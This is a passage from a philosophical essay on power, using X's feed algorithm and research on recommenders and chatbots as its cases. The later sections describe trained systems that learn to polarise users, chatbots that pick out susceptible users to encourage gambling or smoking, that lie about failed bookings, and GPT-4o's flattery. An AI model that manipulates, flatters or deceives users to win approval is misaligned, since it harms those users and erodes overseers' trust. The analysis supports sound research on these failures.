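In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, Morriss classes power with dispositions such as solubility. A dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, a person has the power to do something when they would succeed, under the right conditions, if they chose to do it. Their past actions and the resources they own are evidence of that power, but they are not the power itself.

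Morriss, like Lukes, therefore rejects the exercise fallacy, which equates power with its use, and the vehicle fallacy, which equates it with resources. Measuring X's power by the shift in the table would be an example of the exercise fallacy, and measuring it by the number of X's users would be an example of the vehicle fallacy.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who studies power with the methods of economics, thinks the second mistake is often not a mistake. *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding 2008) argues that resources can measure power if we measure them relative to what other people have. A million dollars gives its owner a great deal of power in a village but very little in a room of billionaires. By that standard, X's owner would have less power if every rival network had as many users. Measuring resources this way works well for money, which most people know how to spend,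 but less well for an audience whose opinions the owner may not know how to change.

Morriss also distinguishes ability, which is what someone can do given suitable conditions, from "ableness", which is what they can do in the conditions they are actually in. A surgeon on a long flight has the ability to remove an appendix, but without instruments she lacks the ableness. The distinction matters when the question is what someone had the power to do at a particular time. X's owner might have had the ability to run a politically neutral feed without having the ableness to do so in July 2023, with the staff, code and users he had then.

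Another distinction, which Abizadeh takes from Morriss, bears directly on unintended effects. To affect something is to make any difference to it, while to effect something is to bring it about or accomplish it. Abizadeh also borrows Morriss's example of a man who pulls out his wallet to give to a beggar and is robbed. The man helped to cause the robbery, since the thief would not otherwise have seen the wallet, but he did not effect it, and it would be perverse to say that he exercised power over the thief. If he were a police officer trying to catch the thief in the act, pulling out the wallet would be an exercise of power.

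Morriss takes power to be about effecting, but this does not commit him to Russell's view that only intended effects count, and Abizadeh does not list him among the writers who hold it. In an ability theory, power depends on what someone could accomplish, which need not depend on what they intended on one occasion. Someone who does something unintentionally has the power to do it if they could have done it deliberately, but the accident alone does not give them that power. The shift in X users' opinions therefore does not show whether X's owner was more like the police officer or the man with the wallet.

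### Could X's owner have done it on purpose?

There is some evidence that a person who controls a ranking can deliberately change political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization (2024)* describes an experiment on 1,256 X users, run without the company's help. The researchers used a browser extension to move certain posts up in some people's feeds and down in others'. These posts, which expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, made up only about a tenth of what participants saw. Within ten days, the reordering had changed how people felt about the other party.

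If outsiders could do that with a browser extension, X could presumably have done it too. But the outsiders changed people's feelings about the other party, which X's own algorithm did not change in 2023. The algorithm changed people's priorities, and nobody has shown that deliberately reordering a feed can shift those in a chosen direction. Being able to change one attitude is some reason to expect that an owner could learn to change another, but it does not show that he already could.

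Prevention looks easier, since X already had a chronological feed and could have made it the default. That would probably have spared users who had not yet spent time on the algorithmic feed. But three quarters of participants were already on it, and turning it off changed nothing measurable for them in seven weeks. So by the summer of 2023 the owner could not have undone the effect for existing users of the algorithmic feed by this method, though he might have tried others, such as prompting people to review the accounts they followed.

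The experiment also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people while millions of others kept theirs. An owner who turned the algorithm off for everyone would change how people post as well as what they see. Activists who relied on the algorithm to find new followers might post less or in a different style, as the Polish and Spanish parties did when Facebook changed its ranking.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement (2026)* models a chronological feed for all users. The change reduced engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. If that is right, X's owner could not be sure how such a change would affect even engagement, the outcome that platforms watch most closely, and its effect on opinions would be harder still to predict.

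Twitter admitted that it could not explain the tilt, which might suggest that the tilt showed no ability at all. Suppose someone opens a safe by spinning the dial at random. She does not have the power to open it, because she cannot do it again, but she would have that power if she had written down the numbers.

The comparison suggests that someone with a method that works has an ability, even if nobody understands why the method works. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and they had the ability to relieve pain all along. In 2021, Twitter knew that its ranking boosted the right in six countries. Its managers could have kept the ranking for that reason without understanding the cause. If they had, they would have been using a power to extend the reach of right-wing politicians.

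They had no such method for changing opinions, because nobody had yet measured the effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues have since shown that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one can change them. Anyone running X can now read about this method. On an ability theory, publishing the study may have given the owner a power he lacked when the effect took place. But the method is crude. It moved opinion in one direction, mainly among people already inclined that way, and it depended on the 2023 algorithm. X can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers.

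### Morriss against Lukes on responsibility

The X case helps show why a defender of the ability theory might agree with Morriss that Lukes's subject was not power. X might pass Lukes's test of foreseeability, since the 2021 study was a public warning that the ranking favoured one side. But foreseeing an effect is different from being able to produce it. A homeowner can foresee that her building works will annoy the neighbours without having any skill in annoying people. When Lukes picks out foreseeable effects on people's interests, he seems to be identifying what someone should answer for. This is worth doing, but on Morriss's view it is a different task from finding out who has power.

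Morriss thinks power bears on responsibility only in that lacking it is an excuse. If I did have the power to prevent something, that excuse fails, but whether I am to blame still depends on what I knew, what else I had to attend to and whether preventing it was my job.

Lukes locates power in order to assign responsibility, and he also wants a positive connection between the two. In *Power and Luck* (2005), he and LaDawn Haglund build responsibility into the idea of power itself. They write that the power of the powerful consists in "being capable of and responsible for affecting" other people's interests.

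Morriss's arrangement avoids the possible circularity in Lukes's test in the Facebook case. Two people who disagree about what a platform owes its users can still agree on whether the owner could have changed the default feed, and what would probably have followed, before they argue about blame.

But under the negative connection, as under Forst's test, a company benefits from not looking into its effects, since X could plead that it had never learned how to steer its users' opinions. Morriss's best reply is that X also had the ability to find out. Four academics without access to X's systems found out with a survey, a browser extension and payments to participants. X could have done the same with far more users, and without relying on them to report which feed they had used. A company that could easily have acquired the power to prevent something can hardly use its failure to do so as an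 excuse.

Like the readers of the news app, the X users whose priorities changed were not complying with anyone. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss argues for defining "power over" more narrowly than most theorists do, and for using a richer vocabulary for the many other ways people influence each other. Someone who accepts this advice could say that X influenced such users on a large scale, and keep "power over" for cases where the owner can get a particular result out of particular people.

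### Powerful or merely lucky?

Suppose that X's owner did nothing to cause the shift in opinion but was pleased by it. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that people who get what they want in this way may only be lucky. Lukes and Haglund set out his definitions before criticising them. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. The chance of success for someone who tries is therefore the sum of the two:

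*success = luck + decisiveness*

Suppose the owner wants immigration to rise on users' lists of priorities over the summer. The chance of this is 70 per cent if he leaves the feed alone and 75 per cent if he orders his engineers to bring it about. His luck is then 0.70 and his decisiveness 0.05. He will probably get what he wants, but almost none of his success would be his own doing.

Barry measures power by decisiveness across many situations, particularly those in which other people want something else. The more opposition someone can overcome, the more powerful they are. In his example, Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier without making it more powerful. By this measure, the X experiment provides little evidence of the owner's power, because it took place in one summer, when many conservative activists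 were posting and many users were ready to follow them. Measuring his power would require knowing whether he could have achieved the same result with a hostile staff and an audience that wanted to read something else.

Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. People are "systematically lucky" when society is arranged so that they get what they want without acting. Capitalists are his main example. Governments in competitive democracies need a growing economy to win re-election, so they look after business even when no business asks them to. To tell this kind of luck from power, Dowding suggests seeing what happens when someone challenges the group's interests. The group is powerful, rather than only lucky, if its members can respond. For X, the test would be whether the owner could turn the ranking back if it favoured the left next year. He could certainly order his engineers to try, but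 it is uncertain whether they would succeed, because nobody has explained the present tilt.

Dowding also warns against the "blame fallacy", which is much the same mistake as Lukes's paranoid fallacy. X users illustrate the warning. Each can click on the "Following" tab, but one person's click does not change the default, the posts that succeed or the habits of other users. To change those, users would have to act together, and they can fail to do so even if nobody stops them. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a later reply to his critics, Dowding still traces powerlessness to collective action problems like this one.

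Lukes and Haglund think that "luck" is the wrong word for benefits that keep arriving. Winning a lottery once is luck, but if someone's interests match the outcome year after year, there must be a reason, and calling it luck avoids looking for one. They argue that Dowding sees luck because he looks at a single moment. A capitalist who inherits a favourable tax system did nothing to create it, but earlier capitalists, politicians and voters did, and the comparison between Scandinavia and other rich countries shows that they could have chosen differently. On this view, an inquiry into X should go back beyond the summer of 2023 to the people who decided in 2016 to rank the feed, later chose the default, and left both in place after the 2021 study.

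Lukes and Haglund also count some failures to act as exercises of power, such as the refusal of the United States to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A failure to act counts only if the agent could feasibly have acted and people could reasonably have expected it to. Changing the default feed was feasible, and the 2021 findings gave people some reason to expect it. If Lukes and Haglund are right, the owner's inaction may be an exercise of power, even though he made no decision about anyone's opinions.

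A third disagreement is about changes in wants. Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. X's feed changed what some people wanted without offering anyone a reward for caring about immigration or threatening anyone for ignoring it, so his definition does not cover that change. Lukes and Haglund answer with John Gaventa's study of a mining valley in the Appalachians, where the owners first defeated the miners in open conflict, then kept their grievances off the agenda, and eventually faced miners who no longer objected. A theory limited to incentives would miss that last stage, when the owners' power was greatest.

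They are right that a definition of power should not exclude changes in wants. Their complaint that luck explains nothing is weaker. In his 2008 article, Dowding says that luck can be analysed as how far different people's preferences converge, and that the structure of society helps to explain why they converge. Applied to X, the explanation would be that the company wants engagement, activists want an audience, and provocative posts bring both, so an owner who shares the activists' politics gets what he wants as a by-product. This is a real explanation, whether or not it is true. It can be tested, and it does not attribute to the owner a power that he may not have. But it does not show that he lacked power either, because, as Dowding allows, someone can be both lucky and powerful.

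### Abizadeh on power without action

Barry (1988) wrote in *The Uses of 'Power'* that those who do well by exercising power should not be confused with "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Abizadeh (2025) replies that some passive beneficiaries are powerful. In cases like the devout tyrant, the power he accepts works through what a person does. He adds another kind, which he calls "elicitory", by which agents get outcomes they favour without any intentional action of their own.

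Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it. When a police officer begins to build a case against him, they kill the officer before the godfather has heard about it. The godfather gave no order, yet Abizadeh thinks it obvious that the officer died because of the godfather's power. The henchmen don't have to fear punishment for this to be true. In one version, the godfather is bedridden and harmless, and they serve him because they can't imagine living otherwise.

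Similarly, engineers at a company who know their owner's politics might keep a version of the ranking that pleases him and drop one that doesn't, and he might never learn that there was a choice. There is no evidence that this happened at X in 2023. If it did, the owner would have had elicitory power over the feed, and through it over some users' priorities, even though he gave no instruction.

Abizadeh holds that an agent has power over an outcome only if the outcome would vary with what the agent wants. Without this condition, his theory would count everyone who is pleased by an event as powerful. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you benefit, but you have elicited the splash only if she would have held back had you wanted the garden dry. Similarly, someone who enjoys clean water all their life from a system that needs no maintenance benefits systematically but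 has no power in the matter, because water would keep coming out of the tap even if they came to prefer kombucha.

For Abizadeh, an agent can have power over an outcome without the agent's wants causing it. He describes a small businessman who cannot move his firm because of family duties. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other business owners could leave if taxes went up. If those owners came to want higher taxes to pay for better schools, the businessman would probably want the same, since his position is like theirs, and the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh says he has structural power because he gets what he wants through his place in the economy. Dowding would call him systematically lucky. The two agree on nearly all the facts, but Abizadeh treats the link between what the businessman wants and what he gets as power, while Dowding reserves the word for what someone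 could get by acting against opposition.

For X, Abizadeh's question is whether the feed's tilt would have been different if the owner had wanted something different. It might not have been, since the ranking favoured the right in most of the countries studied when Twitter had other owners, and still did in the United States after Musk took over. If the tilt comes from what users engage with, it is like the water supply, and an owner who welcomes it only benefits from it. The evidence is thin, because the two studies measured different things and neither included an owner who disliked the tilt and tried to remove it. A better test would apply the same measure to the feed in the months before and after a change of owner, while keeping the mix of posts as steady as possible.

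An owner could also have power by standing ready to act. Abizadeh borrows the case of a farmer who needs rain today and will switch on her rainmaking machine if the sky stays clear. It rains, so she leaves the machine idle. He says she has still exercised power because she made sure of the rain, even though nature caused it. An owner who checked the feed's politics every month and meant to correct any move to the left would be in the same position, provided his correction would work, but an owner who never checked would not. The two feeds would look identical from the outside, so the 2023 experiment could not have distinguished them.

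The activists wrote posts to change X users' minds, and some of those posts appear to have succeeded. Abizadeh describes this kind of contribution with an example in which three assassins push a car off a cliff, though any two would have been strong enough. None of them was indispensable, but each belonged to a pair that was strong enough only with both members, so each was a partial cause and exercised some power together with the others. Changing readers' minds on X took both the activists' posts and a ranking that put them in front of strangers. On Abizadeh's account, the activists therefore exercised a share of power over what some readers wanted, even though the makers of the ranking system may not have cared about the result.

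Abizadeh thinks that people can be answerable for power they never chose to use. We resent friends who forget us and people who enjoy another's pain, even though they did not choose to forget or to enjoy it, because such attitudes reflect what they judge to be important. If the wishes of an owner with elicitory power had shaped the feed without an order from him, he could therefore owe his users an explanation, an apology or a change to the feed. But Abizadeh suggests that it may be wrong for the state to punish him, because he would not have chosen to use that power. If his wishes played no part in the tilt, the case for an apology is weaker, but he is still the person who can change the default.

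## Recommenders and chatbots that learn in simulation to change their users

Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm moved some users' priorities, but they could not tell whether the shift helped the algorithm score well (a selected effect) or was only a side effect. Researchers have studied selected effects mostly in simulation. They write rules for how simulated users react to posts or replies, train a system on those users, and see whether it learns to change them.

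### How a long-run score can reward changing the user

An ordinary feed shows whatever the user is most likely to click now. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to raise its total score over a series of choices. Engineers usually describe the task in four parts. The state is the system's record of the user at a given visit, such as the posts the user recently saw and clicked. The action is the system's choice of post. The reward is the score for that visit, say 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition rule gives the chance of each next state, based on the current state and the action.

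The user's opinions are not among the four parts, but they help determine whether the user clicks, and the posts may change those opinions. A post shown on Monday can therefore affect how many clicks are possible on Thursday.

Suppose a moderate user clicks balanced posts 50% of the time and one-sided posts 30% of the time. After three one-sided posts, the user changes and clicks one-sided posts 80% of the time from then on. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the system shows only one kind of post.

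| Visits counted | Balanced posts only | One-sided posts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The last figure is 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8. A system that maximizes clicks on the next visit alone always shows balanced posts, and the user stays moderate. If it maximizes total clicks over ten visits, it shows one-sided posts and the user changes, because this loses 0.6 of a click over the first three visits but gains 2.1 over the other seven.

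Engineers often make later clicks count for less. If each visit counts for 70 per cent as much as the one before, balanced posts score higher over ten visits, by 1.62 to 1.50. At 80 per cent, one-sided posts score higher, by 2.35 to 2.23. An engineer could choose between those two settings without thinking about politics.

The system doesn't start out with any of these figures. Early in training it picks posts more or less at random, so about one in eight runs of three posts is entirely one-sided. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of total future clicks for every combination of state and action. After each visit, it moves the estimate for the post it showed towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the next state. The high click rate that follows the third one-sided post raises the estimate for showing the third, then the second, and eventually the first. On the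 first visit, a one-sided post ends up with an estimate of 6.5, while a balanced post followed by nine one-sided ones gets 6.2. The system only has to count how many one-sided posts the user has seen to learn this.

A feed can also change people when it optimizes only for the next click. Suppose a second user already clicks 60% of one-sided posts and 50% of balanced ones. The system shows this user one-sided posts from the start, and after three of them the user's click rate on such posts rises to 80%. This user has changed too, but the system would have shown the same posts to someone whose tastes stayed the same.

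### What systems learned from simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders on the same simulated users. Each user's tastes were a point on a circle. At each step, users chose from a selection of items, and their tastes then shifted towards ones they expected future items to satisfy better. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone who moved there.

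The far-sighted recommender moved users' tastes away from where they started and toward a single region. The short-sighted one did the same, but less. The researchers then trained a third version with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. They scored the items users chose both by the users' tastes at the time and by their original tastes.

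| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that engaged users most gave them nothing when judged by their original tastes. Lukes faces this difficulty when he judges a change in wants by the interests of the person who has changed. The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, but left it only about 8 per cent below that of the short-sighted one.

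The researchers built the environment so that a far-sighted system would gain by changing its users, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. Their result shows that a system can learn to use such an opportunity during training, but not how often one exists.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a Q-learning system that recommended political content. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong left user initially clicked 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of centrist and right-wing posts. Research had found that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own, so Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisan users more likely to click posts from their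 own side after seeing one from the other side.

With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. It then recommended mainly right-wing posts, though these users seldom clicked them. For the second half it recommended mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Centrists did not harden in response to any source, and the system gave them what they already liked. It also used this strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

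A much simpler method did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The same finding suggests that a company could have acted differently with little loss.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots rather than feeds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on both.

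In the political setting, the simulated users were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right. One user worried that screens in classrooms were crowding out handwriting and mental arithmetic, and asked what the chatbot thought. The chatbot tended to agree with users even before the training, and afterwards it agreed more strongly, including with the most extreme opinions.

These conversations nearly always consisted of one question and one reply. No user came back the next day with firmer opinions, so the chatbot could not have been rewarded for making opinions firmer. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Their political result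 is evidence that training on approval produces agreement, but not that agreement changes what people want.

In their best-known result, users described problems such as gambling or smoking, and only 2 per cent of them gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. In a variant where half the users were susceptible, the researchers gave those users a liking for red, and the chatbot could pick them out by their favourite colour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2 per cent of susceptible users and the original model. A company that tested its chatbot only on typical users would probably miss such an effect, although anyone who had read the study could foresee it.

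### From simulated users to people

These three studies are now two to five years old, and their systems were small even then. Engineers have since begun using simulated users to build better products. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving from conventional training to reinforcement learning as costly and risky for a large platform, and offers a simulated environment to make the move easier. Its goal is to improve satisfaction within a single session. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests recommenders on a simulated user over ten turns. When the researchers changed a user's past ratings from five stars to one, the simulated user's reactions changed accordingly. The paper still calls the simulator a useful stand-in for training and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

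Other recent work supports that caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models, each playing a user, with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave more favorable ratings. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

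Neither comparison concerned persuasion, and it is unclear which way the errors would bias a study of changing wants. Simulated users who never object may be too easy to lead, but the system gains less by leading users who already rate everything highly.

Real users can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct effect on these people's opinions in the long run. The model is as theoretical as the simulations it complicates, but many real people do mute accounts or leave an app for a month, which the simulated partisan users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study could not do.

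In field data, a lasting change in a user's feed may mean that the recommender has detected an existing taste, not that the user has acquired a new one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a temporary change to what people saw had a lasting effect on their feeds. It traces the effect to the recommender, which had rarely shown these users a certain kind of content and so had little data on whether they liked it. The temporary change produced new clicks, and the system learned from them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that it is hard to tell an existing taste from a new one by behaviour alone. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people what they want, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

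*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations between chatbots and real people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and someone already absorbed in a conversation may prompt the chatbot to send such messages. But if the messages do prolong conversations, a developer who trained a chatbot to make conversations longer would be rewarding it for sending them.

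Simulation can show that if some posts change users in ways that make them click more, a recommender will learn in training to show those posts. It cannot show whether posts change real people in this way, how many people they would change, or whether someone who clicks more one-sided posts has come to want different laws.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a company deployed the ten-visit system from the invented example, and its engineers thought only about clicks. Many people would say that the system manipulated its users, but it is not obvious who the manipulator would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence.

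The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson have proposed an account of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) explains it with an imaginary Instagram algorithm. An engineer trains the algorithm to find videos that people will watch, without foreseeing that it will show them calls to insurrection alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching.

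On the proposed account, behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of the reason the behaviour occurs. The second condition keeps the account from counting almost everything as manipulation. A streak of mud or a stranger's looks may set off a desire in someone who sees them, bypassing that person's reasoning. But the mud is not there because of its effect on people, and the stranger does not look that way because of it, so neither case is manipulation.

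Small changes to these cases alter the verdict. If the shop hired the stranger because faces like his make customers spend more, that effect would help explain why he is there. If the shopkeeper noticed that the mud made passers-by hurry inside, and left it on the pavement for that reason, the effect would explain why the mud is still there, though not how it arrived. A company that keeps a ranking because of what it does to users is much like this shopkeeper, even if the ranking first had that effect by accident.

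The second condition matches the distinction between selected effects and side effects. In the invented example, the change in the moderate user is a selected effect. If one-sided posts didn't change the user's tastes, ten of them would get 3.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for balanced posts, and the system would not have learned to show them. The change in the second user, who already preferred one-sided posts, is a side effect, because the system would have shown the same posts even if they didn't change that user.

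Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a way to test for this. By their definition, a system is exploiting its influence over users if the strategy it learned differs in any situation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can run this test in a simulation by switching that influence off and training the system again. A company cannot switch it off for its actual users, although it could try the test on a good enough model of them.

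The political chatbot's agreement with users is a selected effect under the test, because simulated users gave higher ratings during training to replies that agreed with them. If this agreement also made real people more extreme, that would be a side effect, because each conversation ended before a change of opinion could be rewarded. The agreement could therefore be manipulation on the proposed account, depending on whether it bypasses reasoning, but the increase in extremism could not.

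Selection does not make every change objectionable. Ashton and Franklin observe that people may welcome a change in their tastes, and one of them would be glad to start liking mushrooms. They argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from manipulative ones unless it also considers what people want to want. A language-learning app trained to increase return visits might learn to make its users fond of Portuguese, and most of them would be pleased. Judging cases like this depends on the condition about bypassing rational decision-making, which is vaguer than the condition about explanation.

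### Must somebody intend it, or is indifference enough?

Defenders of the older view say that manipulation without intention is a metaphor. In a widely used definition, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have said elsewhere that the influence must be intentional. Someone might insist on this because of cases like a baby's cry. It moves parents without giving them an argument, and babies cry partly because crying has that effect, so an account that doesn't require intention seems to count all babies as manipulators.

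Its supporters could answer that a cry does not bypass reasoning in the relevant way, because it draws attention to a real need. That may be right, but this answer again relies mostly on the vaguer condition.

Another option is to keep the requirement of intent and look for intent in the system. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They add that this takes no position on whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible. This definition is hard to apply. A Q-learning system has a table of estimates and no explicit plan. Chatbots can write out their reasoning. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model do this, its reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user,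 and sometimes showed a willingness to deceive. But written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, and they drew no firm conclusion about intent.

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that an influence is manipulative when whoever uses it is indifferent to "revealing reasons to users". The manipulator uses whatever gets the result he wants, and needn't want to trick anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this view to a campaign that uses pictures of foreign-looking people because they get a response, and to recommenders that influence how people vote. It says that people can use a recommender manipulatively and that the system itself may also "function" manipulatively.

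Klenk's view matches the intention-free account on the mud and the stranger, since nobody is using either to get a result. The two differ on the second user in the invented example. A company that shows one-sided posts only because they get clicks does not care whether the posts give the user good reasons for anything, so showing them is manipulative on Klenk's view, even though the change in the user's tastes is a side effect.

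That makes his view better at identifying careless companies, but it also covers much ordinary commerce, such as a bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street. The account by Pepp and her colleagues better explains what is distinctive about training. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking. A system that has found one rewarded way to influence people may find another when its makers block the first. A side effect doesn't tend to return like this, so engineers need to know which kind of effect they have to judge whether a fix will last.

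### What turns manipulation into power

Manipulation is a way of influencing people, while power is an ability that someone has, so either can occur without the other. Forst counts a good argument as an exercise of power, though nobody would call it manipulation. A system could also manipulate its users while nobody had any control over the result. Pepp and her colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator, but that alone does not make it a holder of power. They place the duty to take precautions on companies.

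Morriss would ask what the company could accomplish. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the system made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing. A company could use such a system to make its users more partisan but not to win them over to one party, so a party strategist would have little reason to bribe it.

Lukes would ask whether the company could have foreseen the effect and acted differently. Selected effects are easier to foresee than side effects. Anyone who knows that a system maximises clicks over many visits, and that some users click more than others, can work out that it would get more clicks by turning users who click less into users who click more. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also showed how a company might check for this before launch. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict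 how those users would change under a new recommender. The predictions ranked the far-sighted system and its penalised version correctly, but a company relying on them would have underestimated the risk of the unpenalised one. On a measure that combined engagement with closeness to the safer tastes, its predicted score was 8.91 and its true score was 6.33.

The company would also have had real alternatives, including a shorter planning horizon, a penalty or the crude method that earned about as much. If it used a far-sighted system on real people and their political wants changed, Lukes would have good grounds for saying that the company exercised power over them. Forst would still want to know whether anyone at the company had knowingly accepted the change.

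The deciding question in Abizadeh's theory is whether the managers favoured having an effect on their users or only favoured the revenue. Managers can easily favour the revenue without favouring a side effect, because the clicks would have come in anyway. But when training selects for an effect, some of the revenue arrives only because users have changed. If managers know this, it is hard to believe that they wanted only the money. Those who don't know it can still say so sincerely, and the fact that training selected for the effect doesn't mean that they know.

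### Elster's demand for a mechanism

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster raised an objection to Lukes's third dimension of power that bears directly on these systems. He argued that people's resignation may suit their rulers even if the rulers did not produce it. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Poor people with no prospect of a better life may similarly stop wanting one, for their own peace of mind. The benefit to the rulers explains this resignation only if some mechanism leads from one to the other.

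Elster accepted some explanations by benefit. In biology, natural selection supplies the mechanism, because a trait that helps an animal survive gets passed on. But he thought social scientists often wrote as if a similar mechanism operated in society, without showing what it was.

Training is a mechanism of this kind. The system varies its behaviour, and training makes the higher-scoring variations more likely in future. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, we can identify the step at which more clicks from users who had become more partisan led the system to show more of the posts that had made them so. In that simulated world, the benefit to the score does explain why users became more partisan.

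Training explains why a system keeps showing certain posts, but not why reading them changes someone. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule for that change in their simulation, but with real people it still has to be explained. Elster would want to know what happens in the reader, and whether the change is partly the reader's own doing, as it was for the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

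The mechanism also explains less than a critic of the powerful might hope, because training responds only to the score. If a feed hardens attitudes to crime because fearful readers click more, training can explain why it does so. If the harder attitudes also help a party that promises longer prison sentences, that gain has no effect on the training, and the feed would have done the same if the party had lost by it. The company's owner may be delighted with the election result, but Elster's objection applies to that benefit in full. To answer it, a critic would have to find people who noticed the political gain and kept the ranking because of it.

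## The GPT-4o flattery update and whether a model can hold power

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to agree with the users who rated it. OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's managers had not wanted the model to flatter people, and the users whose ratings helped cause the flattery had only been judging single replies. If the update gave anyone power over what people wanted, that power could have belonged to the company, those users or the model itself.

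### Four days in April

OpenAI trains its models on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. One signal may reward correct replies, another may reward safe ones, and a third may reward replies that users like. Engineers choose how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed the model's memory of users and added fresher data. According to the early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of the company's two accounts, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

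Invented figures show how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who made that change might intend only to listen to users more.

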